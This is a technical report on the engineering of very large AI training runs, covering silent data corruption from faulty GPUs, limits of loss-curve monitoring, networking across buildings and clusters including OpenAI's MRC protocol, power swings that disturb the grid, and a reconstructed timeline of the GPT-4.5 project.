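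The training loss was almost identical on all 15 pairs. On the worst server, 2.9% of the values from the attention layers' forward computation were wrong in one test, yet the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size. But the weights drifted steadily away from those on the healthy servers. On one server nothing differed for 450 steps, and then the weights diverged quickly. The weights drifted at a similar speed on most servers, however often the servers made errors. Ma and colleagues conclude that a small error is enough to put training on a different path, which may lead to an equally good model.

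They also fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter model on six sets of questions, and the results mostly support this. The faults changed the model's answers no more than a different random order of the training data did. But on one question set, one server produced a loss spike near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question wrong, while the model from the healthy server scored 91%. Other servers also had spikes, but earlier in training, so the model had time to recover.

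Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits inside matrix multiplications while training models on a single GPU. Only exponent bits had a measurable effect on the loss, and almost all the harm came from errors in the backward pass. In their main test, a fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped four bits at a time in chosen parts of a model, 813 times over about 800 steps.

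| Study | Source of errors | Model | Effect when nothing corrected them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 15 defective servers | Pretraining, similar to Llama 3 8B | Loss almost unchanged; weights drifted |
| Ma and colleagues | The same servers | Fine-tuning, 7 billion parameters | Mostly normal; one model failed completely |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Bit flips about every 100 steps | 60 million parameters | Loss rose from 3.50 to 3.61 |
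| Altenbernd and colleagues | The same | 350 million parameters | Loss rose from 3.25 to 3.37 |
| Altenbernd and colleagues | The same | 1.3 billion parameters | Loss rose from 3.26 to 3.34 |
| Xia and colleagues | 10 wrong numbers per event | About 1 billion parameters | Loss rose by 0.017 |
| Xia and colleagues | 100,000 wrong numbers per event | About 1 billion parameters | Training broke down |

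The bit-flip studies show that corruption can make a model worse, but they inject faults at rates far above those in real clusters. Altenbernd and colleagues call their experiments stress tests. In short runs of their smallest model, the final loss was 7.38 with a fault in every step, 4.77 with a fault in one step in ten, 4.33 with one in a hundred, and 4.30 with one in a thousand, the same as without faults.

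Each fault in the main test set training back by about 30 to 40 steps. If that also held for a large model, one uncorrected fault every 6,700 steps, the rate Google confirmed, would undo about half a percent of the training progress. This rough estimate could be too high, because the researchers placed their faults where they did the most damage and no other replicas diluted the errors. It could also be too low if Google missed many faults.

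It also assumes that injected faults resemble real ones. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a GPU's individual logic gates, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors, and that some faults produced zeros, infinities or NaNs instead. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, an Amazon study on real defective hardware, reports that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training already is. It also reports that NaNs appeared when the researchers trained larger models, so model size may matter too.

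A typical undetected fault most likely produces a slightly different model of about the same quality. The serious danger is a rare large error, particularly near the end of training, when few steps remain to correct it. These experiments were all much smaller than a 100,000-GPU run, so the effect could be greater at that scale.

Repeating a bad step is effective if software detects the error. Altenbernd and colleagues watched for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and recomputed any suspicious step. This returned the final loss to its normal value for all three model sizes and slowed training by about 1%.

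### What monitoring can miss

The loss curve is the most common monitor but one of the weakest. It is noisy even when nothing is wrong. In the GPT-4.5 video, an OpenAI researcher estimates that about half the times the run looked really bad, it turned out to be fine. Zheng and colleagues changed a tenth of the values in a model's computations by 1% or 10%, and the loss at first differed by less than 5%. In another test, wrong values appeared long before the loss changed. By the time engineers see a spike, the latest checkpoints may already contain corrupted weights.

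Errors in the attention mechanism are especially hard to see when they affect queries or keys. Attention compares queries with keys to decide how much weight each earlier token should get, then uses those weights to combine the tokens' values. Because the weights always lie between 0 and 1, a huge error in a query or key only makes the model attend to the wrong tokens, while a huge error in a value passes straight into the result and is easy to notice. Xia and colleagues found that query and key errors barely changed the loss at the time but caused the largest lasting damage of any errors in the forward pass.

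In tests by Xia and colleagues, checks for loss spikes and NaNs gave almost no protection against small faults. The method of Altenbernd and colleagues removed only about a third of the extra loss in the 1-billion-parameter model when each event corrupted 10 numbers, but most of the damage when each corrupted 100,000. Xia and colleagues' own method, which recomputes all queries and keys, performed best in the comparison.

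Google's replay system can also miss corruption, because it repeats only steps with suspicious metrics. The true rate is therefore at least the one corruption in 6,700 steps that it detected.

Checking more of the computation slows the job and can hide the fault. Zheng and colleagues found that comparing results where GPUs exchange data added 4.3% to the running time but covered less than 6% of the tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the computation. Comparing results after every GPU operation covered 74% but made the job take almost eight times as long. On two defective GPUs, the extra checks lowered the error rate, probably because they changed the timing of the work.

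Two ByteDance teams disagree about whether GPU memory is a source of silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues say it isn't, because error-correcting circuits protect it. Lei and colleagues found a GPU in which a single bit in memory changed between the forward and backward passes without triggering those circuits.

Every form of replay can miss a repeatable software bug. If a function always returns the same wrong sum for the same input, every healthy GPU will reproduce that sum, and the checksums will match. To find such a bug, engineers have to compare the result with that of a different program for the same calculation, or read the code line by line, as the engineer at OpenAI did.

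## Training across buildings and clusters

A faulty GPU or a calculation error can disrupt a job of any size, but jobs on about 100,000 GPUs also have problems caused by distance and scale. Their data may have to travel between buildings through a network with millions of parts, and the GPUs draw so much power that they can disturb the electricity grid when they pause.

### One network or several clusters

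Developers can join neighboring buildings with a single network, as Meta does, so the training software can treat all the GPUs as one large cluster. They can also train one model across clusters that have separate networks and slower connections between them. These clusters may be next door to each other or in different parts of the country.

Companies usually split a job across buildings because one building lacks the power, space or chips. At their rated 700 watts each, 100,000 H100 GPUs draw 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers, the network and the cooling. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that data centers have grown from less than 10 megawatts to more than 100. Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft's Azure cloud, has said that at some sizes, training across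 data centers or even regions may be the only feasible way.

How soon a developer reaches that point depends on the site. Salpekar and colleagues write that a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs "inevitably" spans several of Meta's buildings, but xAI put its 100,000-GPU Colossus cluster at a single site. xAI has published much less than Meta about its network, so it's hard to tell how much trouble using a single site saved.

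### Which exchanges can cross long distances

When a developer splits a job across buildings or clusters, which GPUs can be far apart depends on how often they exchange data and whether they can keep computing during the exchange.

GPUs that share a layer under tensor parallelism exchange partial results several times per layer and mostly have to wait for them. Developers therefore keep these GPUs in one server or a few. Connections inside a server carry data about eight times as fast as the network between servers, according to Si and colleagues. GPUs in a pipeline group can do other work during part of the communication delay, and Meta's pipelines often extend over several racks. Replicas exchange gradients only once per step, and a GPU can send the gradients of finished layers while it computes the rest.

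Meta arranges the replicas' gradient exchange as a ring. Each GPU receives a portion of the gradient from one neighbor, adds its own numbers and passes the sum to its other neighbor. The finished sums then travel around the same ring. With N replicas and D bytes of gradient data on each GPU, every GPU sends

2 × (N − 1) / N × D

For a model of 2 trillion parameters on replicas of 8,192 GPUs, D is about half a gigabyte at two bytes per value. With 12 replicas, each GPU sends about 0.9 gigabytes. The exchange ran at roughly 43 gigabytes per second in Meta's benchmarks, so it would take about 0.02 seconds of a 20-second step. At a third of that speed, it would still take less than a tenth of a second.

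### Meta's network between buildings

Meta divides each building into zones and each zone into racks. One layer of switches connects the GPUs in a rack, another connects the racks in a zone, and a third connects the zones. The top switches in each building connect directly to those in the other buildings. The delay between GPUs is 7 times as long between racks as within a rack, 15 times as long between zones and 30 times as long between buildings, because the data passes through more switches and longer cables.

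Links between zones and between buildings have 1/2.8 of full bandwidth, so if every GPU sent data out of its zone at once, each would get about 36% of its normal speed. On the older network that Meta used for Llama 3, each would have got 1/7, or about 14%.

Meta's scheduling software places GPUs that work closely together as near to each other as it can. Developers can also specify how many GPUs a job gets in each rack, zone and building. In the 98,000-GPU test, Salpekar and colleagues kept each replica within one zone or building, so only the gradient exchange had to travel between buildings. The ring suits these lower-bandwidth links because each GPU communicates with only two others.

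The longer delays still caused trouble for standard NCCL. To keep a link busy, a sender needs enough data on its way at any moment:

data in flight = bandwidth × round-trip time

On OpenAI's network, Araujo and colleagues measured a delay of about 5 microseconds between GPUs on the same first-level switch. If the delay within one of Meta's racks is similar, a link needs about 0.4 megabytes in flight within the rack and 13 megabytes between buildings to sustain 43 gigabytes per second. Standard NCCL sent pipeline data in chunks of 128 to 512 kilobytes, which Si and colleagues found too small to hide the delays even between racks and zones. It also had to wait for repeated go-ahead messages from the receiver, which slowed even the gradient exchange between buildings.

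Meta's engineers changed the software so that data goes straight from one GPU's memory to another's after a single control message. But sending everything at once overloaded the switches, so the engineers limited how much data could be in transit, with higher limits for more distant connections. These limits, together with changes to the network, cut the backlog of data in the switches by an order of magnitude compared with Llama 3's training. Meta's communication software as a whole shortened Llama 4's training steps by up to 12%.

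In the test across four buildings, each GPU worked about an eighth faster than in Llama 3's training. The models and software differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but the distance between Meta's buildings evidently didn't cause a large loss of speed.

### GPT-4.5 and training across separate clusters

OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster because it needed more compute and "that compute was not available as part of one cluster", chief system architect Amin Tootoonchian says in the company's video about the run. The quotation comes from *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the video. Tootoonchian also says that OpenAI couldn't have trained the model on precisely the same software and hardware stack as GPT-4, and that its "approach to state management changed".

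In the quoted remarks, he doesn't explain the change. OpenAI probably had to change where it stored the weights and optimizer state and how it restored them after a failure, because a replacement GPU in one cluster might be far from a copy stored in another.

The remarks also don't include the distance between the clusters. Choukse and colleagues, several of whom work at OpenAI, write that a large job can occupy "multiple datacenters in the same grid", but they don't mention GPT-4.5. A grid can cover half a continent, so even datacenters in the same grid could be far apart.

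Bandwidth is a tighter constraint than delay on training across distant clusters. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so a signal needs 5 milliseconds to cover 1,000 kilometers, a tiny part of a 20-second step. If two regions each add up their own gradients and then exchange the totals, each has to send 4 terabytes, or 32 terabits, for a model of 2 trillion parameters. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that the company's long-distance network for AI supported up to 400 terabits per second. With a tenth of that capacity, the exchange would take 0.8 seconds, and the GPUs could do some of it while computing.

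Guthrie's figure describes capacity and was not measured in a training run. But Google had already trained its first Gemini models across several sites by 2023, exchanging gradients between groups of 4,096 chips. Multi-cluster training was therefore feasible before GPT-4.5. OpenAI's main difficulty may have been adapting its own systems, rather than slower training steps.

### Why one slow transfer delays the whole job

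Networks fail often at this size because they contain many more parts than there are GPUs. In StationLM's *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network* (2026), a transcript of an OpenAI podcast, OpenAI engineers Greg Steinbrecher and Mark Handley explain that a GPU's connection to its first switch can use eight lasers, four at each end. Further layers of switches multiply the number of parts. One building contains several thousand switches and millions of optical links, so some part of the network is always failing.

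Even without failures, some transfers arrive late. OpenAI says that a single training step can involve many millions of transfers. If each has a probability p of being late, independently of the others, then for n transfers

P(at least one is late) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a step has 10 million transfers and each has a one-in-a-million chance of delay, an average of ten transfers per step are late, and only about one step in 22,000 has no late transfers.

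Congestion is a common cause of these delays. Conventional networks usually send all the packets of a transfer along one path, so that they arrive in order. When many transfers are assigned to paths at random, some collide on the same path. If there are 256 transfers and 256 equally fast paths, the busiest path usually carries four or five transfers, each running at a quarter or a fifth of full speed. Araujo and colleagues found that such collisions limited a standard protocol with one connection per transfer to about half the possible speed in a ring exchange among 64 GPUs.

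When a link fails in a conventional network, the switches have to exchange updates and calculate new routes, which can take seconds or tens of seconds. The job may stall or crash in the meantime. Before OpenAI changed its network, losing the link between a GPU's network card and its first switch ended the job. Congested links, overheating GPUs and overloaded CPUs can also cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

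In the GPT-4.5 video, Tootoonchian says he would prefer not to have to worry about whether "the transport network will do its job and keep running." OpenAI's later network does much of what he wanted.

### How OpenAI's new network avoids failures

OpenAI spent two years developing Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia, and released the design in May 2026. MRC is a protocol that defines how network cards send data, and OpenAI built the rest of the network around it.

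The network consists of several parallel networks, or planes. A network card that would normally have one connection of 800 gigabits per second instead has eight of 100, each to a different switch. A switch with 64 ports at 800 gigabits can then serve as one with 512 ports at 100. In each plane, a first-level switch uses 256 ports for GPUs and 256 for second-level switches, and each second-level switch connects to 512 first-level ones. The number of GPUs that two levels of switches can connect is therefore

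256 × 512 = 131,072

A conventional network with the same switches and full bandwidth would need three levels for 65,536 GPUs and four for 100,000. Compared with a three-level network, OpenAI's design needs two-thirds of the optical parts and three-fifths of the switches. If a card loses one of its eight connections, it loses an eighth of its bandwidth, but the job keeps running.

MRC sends each transfer's packets over many paths at once, typically 128 to 256, divided equally among the planes. Packets can arrive in any order because each one carries the memory address where its data belongs. When a path becomes congested, switches mark the packets on it, and the sender temporarily avoids that path.

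If a packet is lost, the sender stops using its path, resends the data by another route, and tests the old path in the background. Packets can also be lost because too many GPUs are sending to the same destination. In that case, a crowded switch can remove a packet's contents and forward only the header. The header prompts the receiver to request the data again and distinguishes congestion from a broken link.

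OpenAI also stopped its switches from finding new routes on their own. Each packet instead lists the switches it should pass through, and the switches follow fixed tables. Araujo and colleagues explain that if the switches could still change routes, the network card would first avoid a broken path, and then the switches would rearrange the routes and upset the balance of traffic again. Fixed routes also make faults easier to find, because engineers know exactly which path each test packet took. OpenAI's monitoring software sends these packets over every link every millisecond.

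Araujo and colleagues say that MRC can avoid a failed link between switches within a few tens of microseconds. But when a network card loses one of its own connections, the software typically needs a few seconds to redirect all its traffic.

### Link flaps and switch failures during training

OpenAI has recorded several link flaps a minute between first- and second-level switches during a very large pretraining job, with almost no effect on speed. Each transfer uses so many paths that it often loses just one packet when a link flaps. Engineers now leave unreliable links in service and treat repairs as low priority. Previously they had to take a bad link out of use and coordinate the repair with other teams.

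Most of the production results come from a cluster with four planes of 200 gigabits per second rather than eight of 100. When a 75,000-GPU job started there, the network cards had no list of broken links and had to detect them from lost packets. Each connection lost fewer than five packets on average in the first minute. Within a couple of minutes, losses fell below one packet per second per network card, or one in 25 million at full speed.

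Second-level switches had to be rebooted four times during a 75,000-GPU job. In one case, a switch stayed on but stopped forwarding data. About a quarter of the connections lost packets, roughly 580,000 in total, and the job slowed briefly until the cards stopped using the switch. Software then rebooted the switch automatically, with no further effect on training.

Faults closer to the GPUs waste more training time. A glitch in a first-level switch slowed a 50,000-GPU job by about 25% for a minute, losing the equivalent of about 15 seconds of training. A crash that required a 10-minute restart would have lost about 40 times as much.

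Some network failures can still stop a job that uses MRC. All of a card's connections pass through the same optical transceiver, so if the transceiver fails, the card loses its connections on every plane. Araujo and colleagues say this happens during large runs but is rare. Persistent packet loss also slows MRC. In a test on 64 GPUs with 1% of packets lost on all planes, it ran at only about a third of its intended speed, though the standard protocol was practically unusable. These comparisons with other protocols come from small clusters because OpenAI and its partners had no large cluster where they could test MRC against the others.

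If other clusters resemble Meta's, fewer network failures wouldn't greatly reduce total interruptions. Switches, cables and unexplained NCCL timeouts together caused only 14.3% of interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job. OpenAI's older network may have been worse. MRC also reduces congestion and repair work, which don't appear in counts of interruptions.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, before Steinbrecher and Handley's team first deployed the MRC protocol later that year on newer hardware. GPT-4.5 was therefore probably trained on a network where a single bad link could still crash the job. The two years of work on MRC suggest that OpenAI considered such crashes a serious obstacle to larger runs, but it hasn't published how much time GPT-4.5 lost to them.

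### How synchronized GPUs disturb the power supply

A GPU draws close to its maximum power while computing and can fall close to its idle level while waiting for data. In a synchronous job, all the GPUs do this at nearly the same time, so their total power draw swings. According to Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026), the data center industry first noticed these swings in 2023. Serving trained models to users doesn't produce the same pattern.

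*A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates the size of the swing for H100s. A GPU falls from 700 watts to about 100, and the power supply delivers 90% of what it takes from the grid:

(700 − 100) / 0.9 = 667 watts per GPU

For 100,000 GPUs, the swing would be 66.7 megawatts. This assumes that every GPU goes fully idle at the same moment, so a job that computes during its data exchanges should have smaller swings. The estimate also excludes CPUs and cooling. By the same calculation, Llama 3's 16,384 GPUs would have caused swings of about 11 megawatts, near the low end of the "tens of megawatts" that the Llama team reported.

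Power plants can't follow such rapid changes. Nvidia says they need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand. Repeated swings can also cause resonance, in which regular small pushes build up a large oscillation, as on a playground swing. Choukse and colleagues list the ranges in which this can happen:

| Frequency | What can oscillate |
|---|---|
| Below 1 cycle per second | Distant parts of the grid joined by long transmission lines |
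| About 1 to 2.5 cycles per second | Generators in the same power plant or in neighboring plants |
| About 7 to over 100 cycles per second | The shafts of large turbines and generators |

Most of the variation in the large H100 job they measured was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second, which overlaps with the first two ranges. Meta's 20-second steps repeat at 0.05 cycles per second, below the range of 0.1 to 20 that Choukse and colleagues give as a typical utility limit, but shorter pauses within each step can cause faster swings.

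The evidence of danger to the grid is still mostly indirect. Choukse and colleagues say that utilities have documented the effects of synchronized computing, but the source they cite dates from 2019, before clusters of this size existed. Their one detailed example is an unstable generating unit in Florida that caused oscillations of about 200 megawatts in January 2019, without serious disruption. Those oscillations were three times the calculated swing for 100,000 H100s. But larger clusters with more powerful chips could exceed 200 megawatts, and a utility can impose limits on a data center before any damage occurs.

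### What steadier power costs

The simplest way to smooth the load is to give idle GPUs extra work. Choukse and colleagues built Firefly, a program that runs unnecessary matrix multiplications whenever activity drops. It can keep a GPU at full power, but it slowed training by up to 5%, used many CPU cores to monitor power every millisecond, and wasted energy. A fault in the program can also crash the training job. Meta's 32,000-GPU job lost 3% to 5% of its time to interruptions, about as much as a 5% slowdown would take.

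Nvidia's newer GB200 chips have built-in power smoothing. The operator sets how fast power may rise or fall, a minimum power level, and how long the chip should hold that level after work stops. In a simulation based on the measured H100 job, a minimum of 90% of rated power increased energy use by 10.5%. Since short peaks can reach 110% of rated power, the load can still vary by about 20% of rated power. That would be too much if, for example, a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts.

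The hardware feature also wears out with use. Choukse and colleagues consider its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, but say that only real use will show how long it lasts. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* estimates that it lasts one to two years and calls it impractical in the long term. Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Oracle, which was presenting its own software alternative, both have an interest in the answer.

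Storage in each rack, such as batteries, wastes much less energy because it charges during pauses and discharges during computing. It handles fast swings well, but covering the start or end of a job would require very large, expensive storage. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage for the regular swings and GPU smoothing for starts and stops.

Interruptions make jobs start and stop much more often. A 100,000-GPU job that fails every 30 to 50 minutes and restarts completely each time would drop most of its power load and build it up again 29 to 48 times a day. According to Araujo and colleagues, OpenAI starts its large jobs slowly to avoid destabilizing the grid. This makes each restart take longer.

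Partial recovery doesn't fully avoid the problem, because the healthy replicas also pause at first. In Meta's test, this pause triggered the power-smoothing software, and the resulting 45-second delay wasted about 1,200 GPU-hours. Meta's engineers have since found a workaround. Without it, a job that failed every 30 to 50 minutes would lose 1.5% to 2.5% of its time to power smoothing alone.

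## Engineering time: the work before and during the GPT-4.5 run

Effective training time covers only the run itself. It leaves out the months of preparation and trial runs beforehand, the people the work occupies, and any period when the job keeps running but far below its planned speed. The length of a whole project is

project time = preparation + total arithmetic / (GPUs × peak speed × utilization × effective training time)

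Suppose a run is planned to take six months with 95% effective training time. If failures lower effective training time to 77%, the run takes about 7.4 months. If slow code instead halves utilization, the run takes a year, even though effective training time is still 95%.

OpenAI's video on GPT-4.5 is the main public account of such delays in a very large run. The quotations here come from Deciphr AI and Lockwood, whose page *GPT 4.5* annotates the video. *Behind GPT-4.5* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives further details, but it is a consulting company's column written with the help of AI, so details found only there are less certain.

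### A year of preparation

OpenAI's team started the project "basically two years ago or so", when it knew a big new cluster was coming, and worked on it for about a year before the run began. It wanted a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. Nobody can measure that directly, but Lockwood quotes a remark that OpenAI treated each whole version number as a 100-fold increase, presumably in computing. On that scale, half a version is a tenfold increase (√100), which fits the name GPT-4.5.

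Six to nine months before the run began, the machine learning researchers and the systems engineers started working together much more closely than on earlier projects. They designed the model's architecture jointly because it determines how much computing, memory and network capacity each training step needs. One speaker says there is no general answer to whether the network, the memory or the processors limit training, since a team can shift demand from one to another. If the network is slow, for example, the team can choose a design that exchanges less data and keeps more in memory. It has to choose early, though, because the shape of the weight matrices is hard to change once training has started, while communication code is much easier to replace.

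Only part of that year went to problems that better tools would have avoided, and OpenAI hasn't said how much. The cluster wasn't ready when the project began, and the researchers would have needed time to choose a design even if all the hardware and software had worked perfectly.

### Trial runs and their limits

Before the main run, the team carried out what one speaker calls "a number of very large de-risking runs" to test whether new features still worked as training got bigger. According to Hamamoto, the team started from GPT-4's configuration and added new elements one at a time.

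Testing a change only in a small model can be misleading. Suppose that change A lowers the test loss by 1% in a small model, by 0.5% in a model ten times as large, and by 0.25% in one a hundred times as large, while change B lowers it by 0.4% in all three. A looks much better in the smallest model, but B is the one to keep. The team needs trials at several sizes, and the largest trials use most of the computing. Three trials that each use a tenth of the main run's computing add 30% to what the main run uses, and the main run's effective training time doesn't include any of this. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its trials.

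Trials are worse at finding rare faults. If a fault would occur 100 times in the main run, a trial on a tenth of the GPUs for a tenth of the time would encounter it once on average and have a 37% chance of missing it. Hamamoto quotes OpenAI's Amin Tootoonchian as saying that the company sees types of failure that the hardware vendors have never seen.

Meta found a way to test part of its system at full scale without GPUs. Salpekar and colleagues couldn't regularly use 100,000 GPUs for software tests, and they began before the GPUs were available. They built a tool that runs the training program on CPUs, which Meta has in much greater supply, and replaces the modules written for GPUs with simple stand-ins. Many stand-ins skip the arithmetic and pass on only the dimensions of each result, which is enough for the program to continue to its next step. Others send messages through CPU communication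 software instead of NCCL. The programs that load and prepare the data run as normal, and the tool also tests outside services the job needs, such as scheduling, storage and logging.

The tool exposed many bugs, as well as the 9-second delay in the replicas' agreement on members. Added to a 20-second step, that delay would have cut the job's output by 31%. The loss wouldn't have appeared in effective training time, because the job would never have stopped. Meta's engineers eventually reduced the delay to 0.7 seconds, which lowers the loss to about 3%. The real cluster later matched that figure, so the emulation was accurate in this case.

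However, the tool can't find faults in GPU code or predict how often new GPUs will break. Because a stand-in skips the arithmetic, a bug like the one in torch.sum that affected GPT-4.5 could easily go unnoticed. OpenAI's trials could in principle have revealed both problems, but the torch.sum bug still reached the main run.

### Starting with known problems

OpenAI's team started the run before everything worked. "We almost always go into a launch with a lot of unresolved issues," one speaker says, and another remark in Deciphr AI's notes is that a launch without bugs is very unlikely. The speakers describe balancing fixes before launch against unreasonable delay to the run.

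There is a good economic argument for launching early. If the cluster is ready but the known repairs will take a month, waiting means a month without useful training. If the team instead starts at 40% of the planned speed and makes the repairs during the run, it gains the equivalent of 12 days at full speed. It also discovers problems that only the real job can trigger.

The argument for starting early fails if a fault damages the model. Slow code only delays the run, and a crash loses the work since the last checkpoint, but an error in the weights may force the team to discard weeks of training and lose whatever time the early start gained. The team therefore needs to know which kind of fault each unresolved issue is. This can be difficult to determine, as it was with the torch.sum bug, whose symptoms the team had mistaken for several unrelated problems.

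Repairs during a run also take engineers' time away from operating it. The same engineers have to keep the job running, watch its loss curves and test new code, and they may have to restart the job each time they install that code.

### The slow start and the estimated finish

According to Hamamoto, OpenAI's infrastructure team typically begins a run "far from where we expected to be". One reason is new hardware. A speaker in the video says failure rates on a new generation of machines are "quite significant earlier in the run" and drop a great deal as the team learns the equipment. This supports the suspicion that Meta's estimate of a failure every 18 minutes on 100,000 GPUs partly reflects a new cluster, although OpenAI gives no rates of its own.

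Early failures also make planning harder. A team that sets aside only enough spare machines for a mature cluster may run out in the first weeks. More generally, planning for the steady state can lead to poor availability at the start, according to Deciphr AI's notes.

The run sped up after the engineers solved a few outstanding issues. One speaker remembers "a big performance boost" and a visible change in the team's mood. He says the estimated finish on the project's status tracker "constantly shifted from, let's say, two years to something tangible". A speaker also says that some changes made during the run worked better than the team had expected. The notes list both system and algorithmic improvements after the launch, so these changes may have improved the model as well as its speed.

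Two years is probably a loose figure, given the words "let's say", and "something tangible" is vague. If the project began in spring 2023 and preparation took a year, the main run started around spring 2024. OpenAI released the model on February 27, 2025, so the run would have lasted at most about ten months. Finishing two years' work in ten months would have required an average of about 2.4 times the early speed, and finishing in six months would have required four times.

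The code changes that ByteDance's engineers kept making during training show how much of this might be due to ordinary improvement. In the better of their two 9,600-GPU jobs, utilization rose to 1.58 times its initial level. A job that would take two years at its initial speed would still take 15 months if it ran 1.58 times as fast from the first day.

OpenAI therefore must have done more than ByteDance, if the two-year figure is even roughly right. Its tracker may have counted stoppages too, in which case the gains in utilization and effective training time multiply. For example, if utilization rose by half and effective training time went from 40% to 80%, the job would progress three times as fast. OpenAI could also have added GPUs during the run or reduced the amount of training. It isn't clear from the quotations which of these happened.

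Whatever the cause, a slow start can easily lose more training time than hardware failures do. A job that runs at a third of its planned speed for a month loses 20 days' worth of training. With 90% effective training time, failures would take 200 days to cause the same loss.

### Hundreds of people, then a handful

A speaker says GPT-4.5 took "hundreds of people" and "almost all of OpenAI's effort". In the same video, the team estimates that a handful of people could now retrain a GPT-4-class model on the new systems. According to Deciphr AI's notes, retraining is easier because of experience and improved systems.

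If this is right, OpenAI won't have to repeat much of the engineering work it did for GPT-4.5. Later runs can reuse the multi-cluster training software, the diagnostic tools and the corrected code, and can skip many trials because the team already knows a design that works. Attributing all of this work to GPT-4.5 overstates the model's cost, since later models also benefit.

But the saving applies to runs of a size the team has already mastered. Tootoonchian describes GPT-4.5 as "at the edge of what we could keep up with" on the existing systems. For another tenfold increase, he would want fault tolerance designed together with the training job, so that his staff no longer carry "the operational burden" of keeping the run going. Each large increase in scale may require new one-time engineering work. At Meta, restarting the whole job worked well enough on 32,000 GPUs, but engineers had to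 develop a new recovery method for 100,000.

Both staffing figures are imprecise. The estimate of a handful of people probably excludes those who maintain the clusters, the data and the shared software. "Almost all of OpenAI's effort" can't describe the full two years, because some staff must have been building other models. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, points out that OpenAI had already released o1 and o3-mini, reasoning models that work through a problem step by step before answering. The phrase may fit the busiest months of the run.

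### How the account compares with news reports

The video has weaknesses as evidence because the speakers are recalling a project they are proud of, in their own company's production, and they show no logs and give few dates. The transcripts also contain errors, such as "code design" where the speakers mean co-design. News reports mostly rely on unnamed insiders, but some appeared before anyone knew how the project would end.

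The most detailed is a Wall Street Journal article of December 2024 by Seetharaman (2024), *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*. According to the passages in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, Microsoft had expected the new model, code-named Orion, around mid-2024. OpenAI had by then conducted at least two large training runs, each of which takes months. Put together with the video, this gives an approximate chronology:

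| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2023 | OpenAI starts work on GPT-4's successor | Slashdot and Deciphr AI |
| Second half of 2023 | Researchers and systems engineers begin closer joint design | Inferred from "six or nine months" before the run |
| Around spring 2024 | The main run starts | Inferred from a year of preparation |
| Mid-2024 | Microsoft expects the model | Slashdot |
| By December 20, 2024 | OpenAI has conducted at least two large runs | Slashdot |
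| February 27, 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-4.5 | OpenAI |

The newspaper and the video agree on when the work began. The newspaper also reports that Microsoft expected the model by mid-2024, a deadline OpenAI missed by about eight months. The main run started in spring, so meeting that deadline would have left only a few months for pretraining and the testing and refinement that follow it. Unless Microsoft's expectation was unrealistic, the project was probably already late when the main run began, so some of the delay must have arisen during preparation.

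The number of runs is harder to reconcile. The speakers describe one main run after several large trials, and the newspaper may have counted a trial as one of the two runs it reported. But the newspaper describes both as attempts to make Orion smarter, which sounds more like training the final model than testing a component. If OpenAI abandoned a full attempt, the quoted remarks omit what may have been the project's largest single loss. One of the runs may instead have been a trial that the team would have kept if the result had been good enough.

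Accounts also conflict over what OpenAI set out to build. Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI originally intended Orion to be GPT-5 but that it never showed the expected jump in ability. Under the naming convention in the video, a model with a tenfold increase would have been called GPT-4.5 from the beginning. Both accounts were given afterward, so neither establishes what the company planned in 2023.

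Bloomberg reported in late 2024, according to Futurism, that Orion had improved less on its predecessor than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Pretraining must have been well advanced for anyone to make that comparison. If it ended in about November, the run took about seven months and averaged 3.4 times the speed implied by the two-year estimate. However, staff can test an unfinished model, so the November date is also uncertain.

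Some of the delay may have had causes other than faults. OpenAI was developing its reasoning models in the same period, and they would have needed researchers and GPUs that could otherwise have gone to Orion. Kahn reports that OpenAI was still short of computing capacity at the release and made most paying users wait until the following week. Engineering trouble therefore probably added much less time to GPT-4.5 than the nearly two years between the releases.

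## Engineering friction and diminishing returns as explanations of slow progress

*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* (Chow and Gross-Whitaker, 2025) reports that every model OpenAI released in the two years after GPT-4 was smaller than GPT-4. GPT-4.5 broke that pattern in February 2025 but disappointed many people. It cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o (Fortune, 2025), yet OpenAI's launch video showed it trailing o3-mini, a far cheaper reasoning model. Engineering problems delayed GPT-4.5, but even a run without them might have finished late or brought little improvement.

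### What friction can cost

Faults, bugs and coordination problems can waste compute, delay a model or reduce its quality. Compute is wasted when GPUs sit idle or repeat work. Quality is reduced when the finished model predicts text less well than it would have after a clean run with the same compute.

If failures use up 20% of the planned computing, the team can stop on the planned date with 20% less training, or train 25% longer and get the planned model. But training longer doesn't necessarily remove an error that stays in the weights.

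Some of the time between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 was probably spent waiting for hardware, which isn't friction in this sense because a team that made no mistakes would have had to wait too. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, says that a pretraining run occupies a whole data center for months and that the next one needs a new data center, which takes years to build.

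### Three meanings of diminishing returns

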